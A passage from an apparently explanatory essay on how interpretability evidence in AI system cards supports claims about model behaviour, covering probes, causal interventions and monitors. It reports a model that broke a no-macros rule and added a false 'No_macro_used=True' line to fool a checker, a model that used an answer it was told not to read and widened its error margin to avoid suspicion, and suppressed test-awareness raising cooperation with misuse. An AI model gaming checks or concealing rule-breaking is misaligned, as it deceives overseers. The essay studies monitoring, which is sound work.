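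The assessment of Mythos Preview contains similar descriptions of the model's activations without such a test. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, but it used them and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. These descriptions referred to misleading an automatic checker, although the model wrote nothing about being graded. Anthropic states that it did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected the model's output.

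The researchers did run an intervention on evaluation awareness. Awareness had appeared in the descriptions for 7.6 percent of the model's turns in simulated audits, mostly unspoken, compared with about 0.3 percent in real coding sessions. The researchers then suppressed three directions related to this awareness in an early version of the model, using a strength of a tenth of the average activation length. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

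The controls were directions built in the same way from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. These had smaller or non-significant effects. They are better controls than the random latents used for Sonnet 4.5 because they match the tested directions in construction as well as strength.

### Prediction without a cause

A feature can even predict a behaviour that it works against. Similarly, people who take insulin tend to have higher blood sugar than people who don't, although insulin lowers it. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that observation alone could predict how small models would handle unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment.

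They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Each training sequence either had properly nested brackets, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could succeed by checking the nesting or by just counting. Its answer on the sequence ")(" shows which rule it learned, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting errors in familiar sequences, and these models usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one kind of error-tracking head, as expected, but strengthened it in models with another kind. The presence of that second kind of head predicted that a model would apply the rule, even though the heads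 interfered with it. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern of results.

This result is less directly useful to an evaluator, because Li and colleagues learned which heads predict the rule by comparing many models whose behaviour they already knew. A developer assessing one large model does not have many such models to compare. She could compare thousands of transcripts from that model, but she would then be predicting differences between transcripts rather than between models.

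Intervention results didn't transfer well to unfamiliar inputs either. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. An evaluator who ablated a component only on ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

### Causes as more robust predictors

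Causal evidence can still make a monitor more reliable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) aimed to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly, including after the style of the questions changed.

One of their methods, *counterfactual simulation*, first uses interventions to find where the model stores an intermediate result. For example, to decide whether a price falls within a range, the model must work out whether it is above the lower limit. The researchers then copy the result stored for a new question into the model's processing of other questions that it answers correctly. If those answers change as they should, the researchers predict that the model will also get the new question right.

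They compared this with an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt. The table shows AUROC for four of their ten changes:

| Task | Change in the questions | Probe, before | Probe, after | Simulation, before | Simulation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Currency format | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object | Language | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| General knowledge | Distracting text added | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.785 | 0.810 |
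| Following instructions | Different wording | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.919 | 0.772 |

The probe was slightly better on three of these four tasks before the change, but worse on all four afterwards. Across all ten changes, counterfactual simulation was the best method eight times and improved average AUROC by nearly 14 percent over earlier methods.

Some of this advantage comes from the method rather than the choice of features, since counterfactual simulation runs new interventions for every question. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe in different places. On the changed questions, probes averaged 0.78 on the activations that interventions had identified as causal and 0.71 on the last token. This difference is smaller but still useful, and a probe needs no further interventions once it is in use.

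Huang and colleagues' findings are compatible with Li and colleagues'. A predictor doesn't have to be a cause, but a cause is more likely to keep predicting when the inputs change. This matters for a flag like Anthropic's, because a developer may set its threshold on training transcripts and then want to use it on real conversations. The developer would have to measure the flag's accuracy again on those conversations, whether or not the latent is a cause.

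A monitor can also stop working if developers train the model against it. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the flags revealed, but never used the latents' activity directly as a training signal. The BLOCK-EM experiments support this restraint, because misalignment returned by other routes when training penalised a fixed set of latents.

### Which claims need an intervention

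The two system cards contain several kinds of claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Need to intervene? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| This transcript deserves a closer look | No | Problems are more common in flagged transcripts than in a random sample |
| The model recognised that it was breaking a rule | Not on the model's activations | The reading changes correctly when the situation changes |
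| Recognising tests makes the model behave better | Yes | Suppressing the recognition changes behaviour more than matched random directions do |
| A change in this latent explains the improvement during training | Yes | Undoing the change, at its natural size, undoes the improvement |
| Suppressing this latent will make the model safer | Yes | Suppression works at the planned strength, without causing other harm |

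For the third claim, an evaluator can also intervene on the input by making the test more realistic. She doesn't need to know which latents represent the test, but the rewritten scenario may differ from the original in other ways that affect behaviour.

A prediction from gradients doesn't satisfy the last three rows, even if a report describes it in causal terms. Anthropic sometimes used gradient attribution to identify "causally important" latents in Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph of gradient attributions to support an explanation of why Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator. The tool had returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, which it had apparently worked out beforehand. The graph is consistent with that explanation, but they could have tested the explanation by replacing the model's stored answer and checking whether the reported number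 changed.

Claims that a model *didn't* intend something are harder to support. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a database search returned the answer to the model's task, which it had been told not to read. The model used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic suggests that the search itself was an accident, because no worrying latents were active when the model wrote it. But in the case of the deleted test file, descriptions of the activations mentioned a grader while no latent did, and the researchers suspected that their autoencoder had failed to learn the relevant latent. The same could be true of the database search. Before treating the absence of active latents as evidence of an accident, the researchers would have to show that these latents are active when the model makes such a search on purpose.
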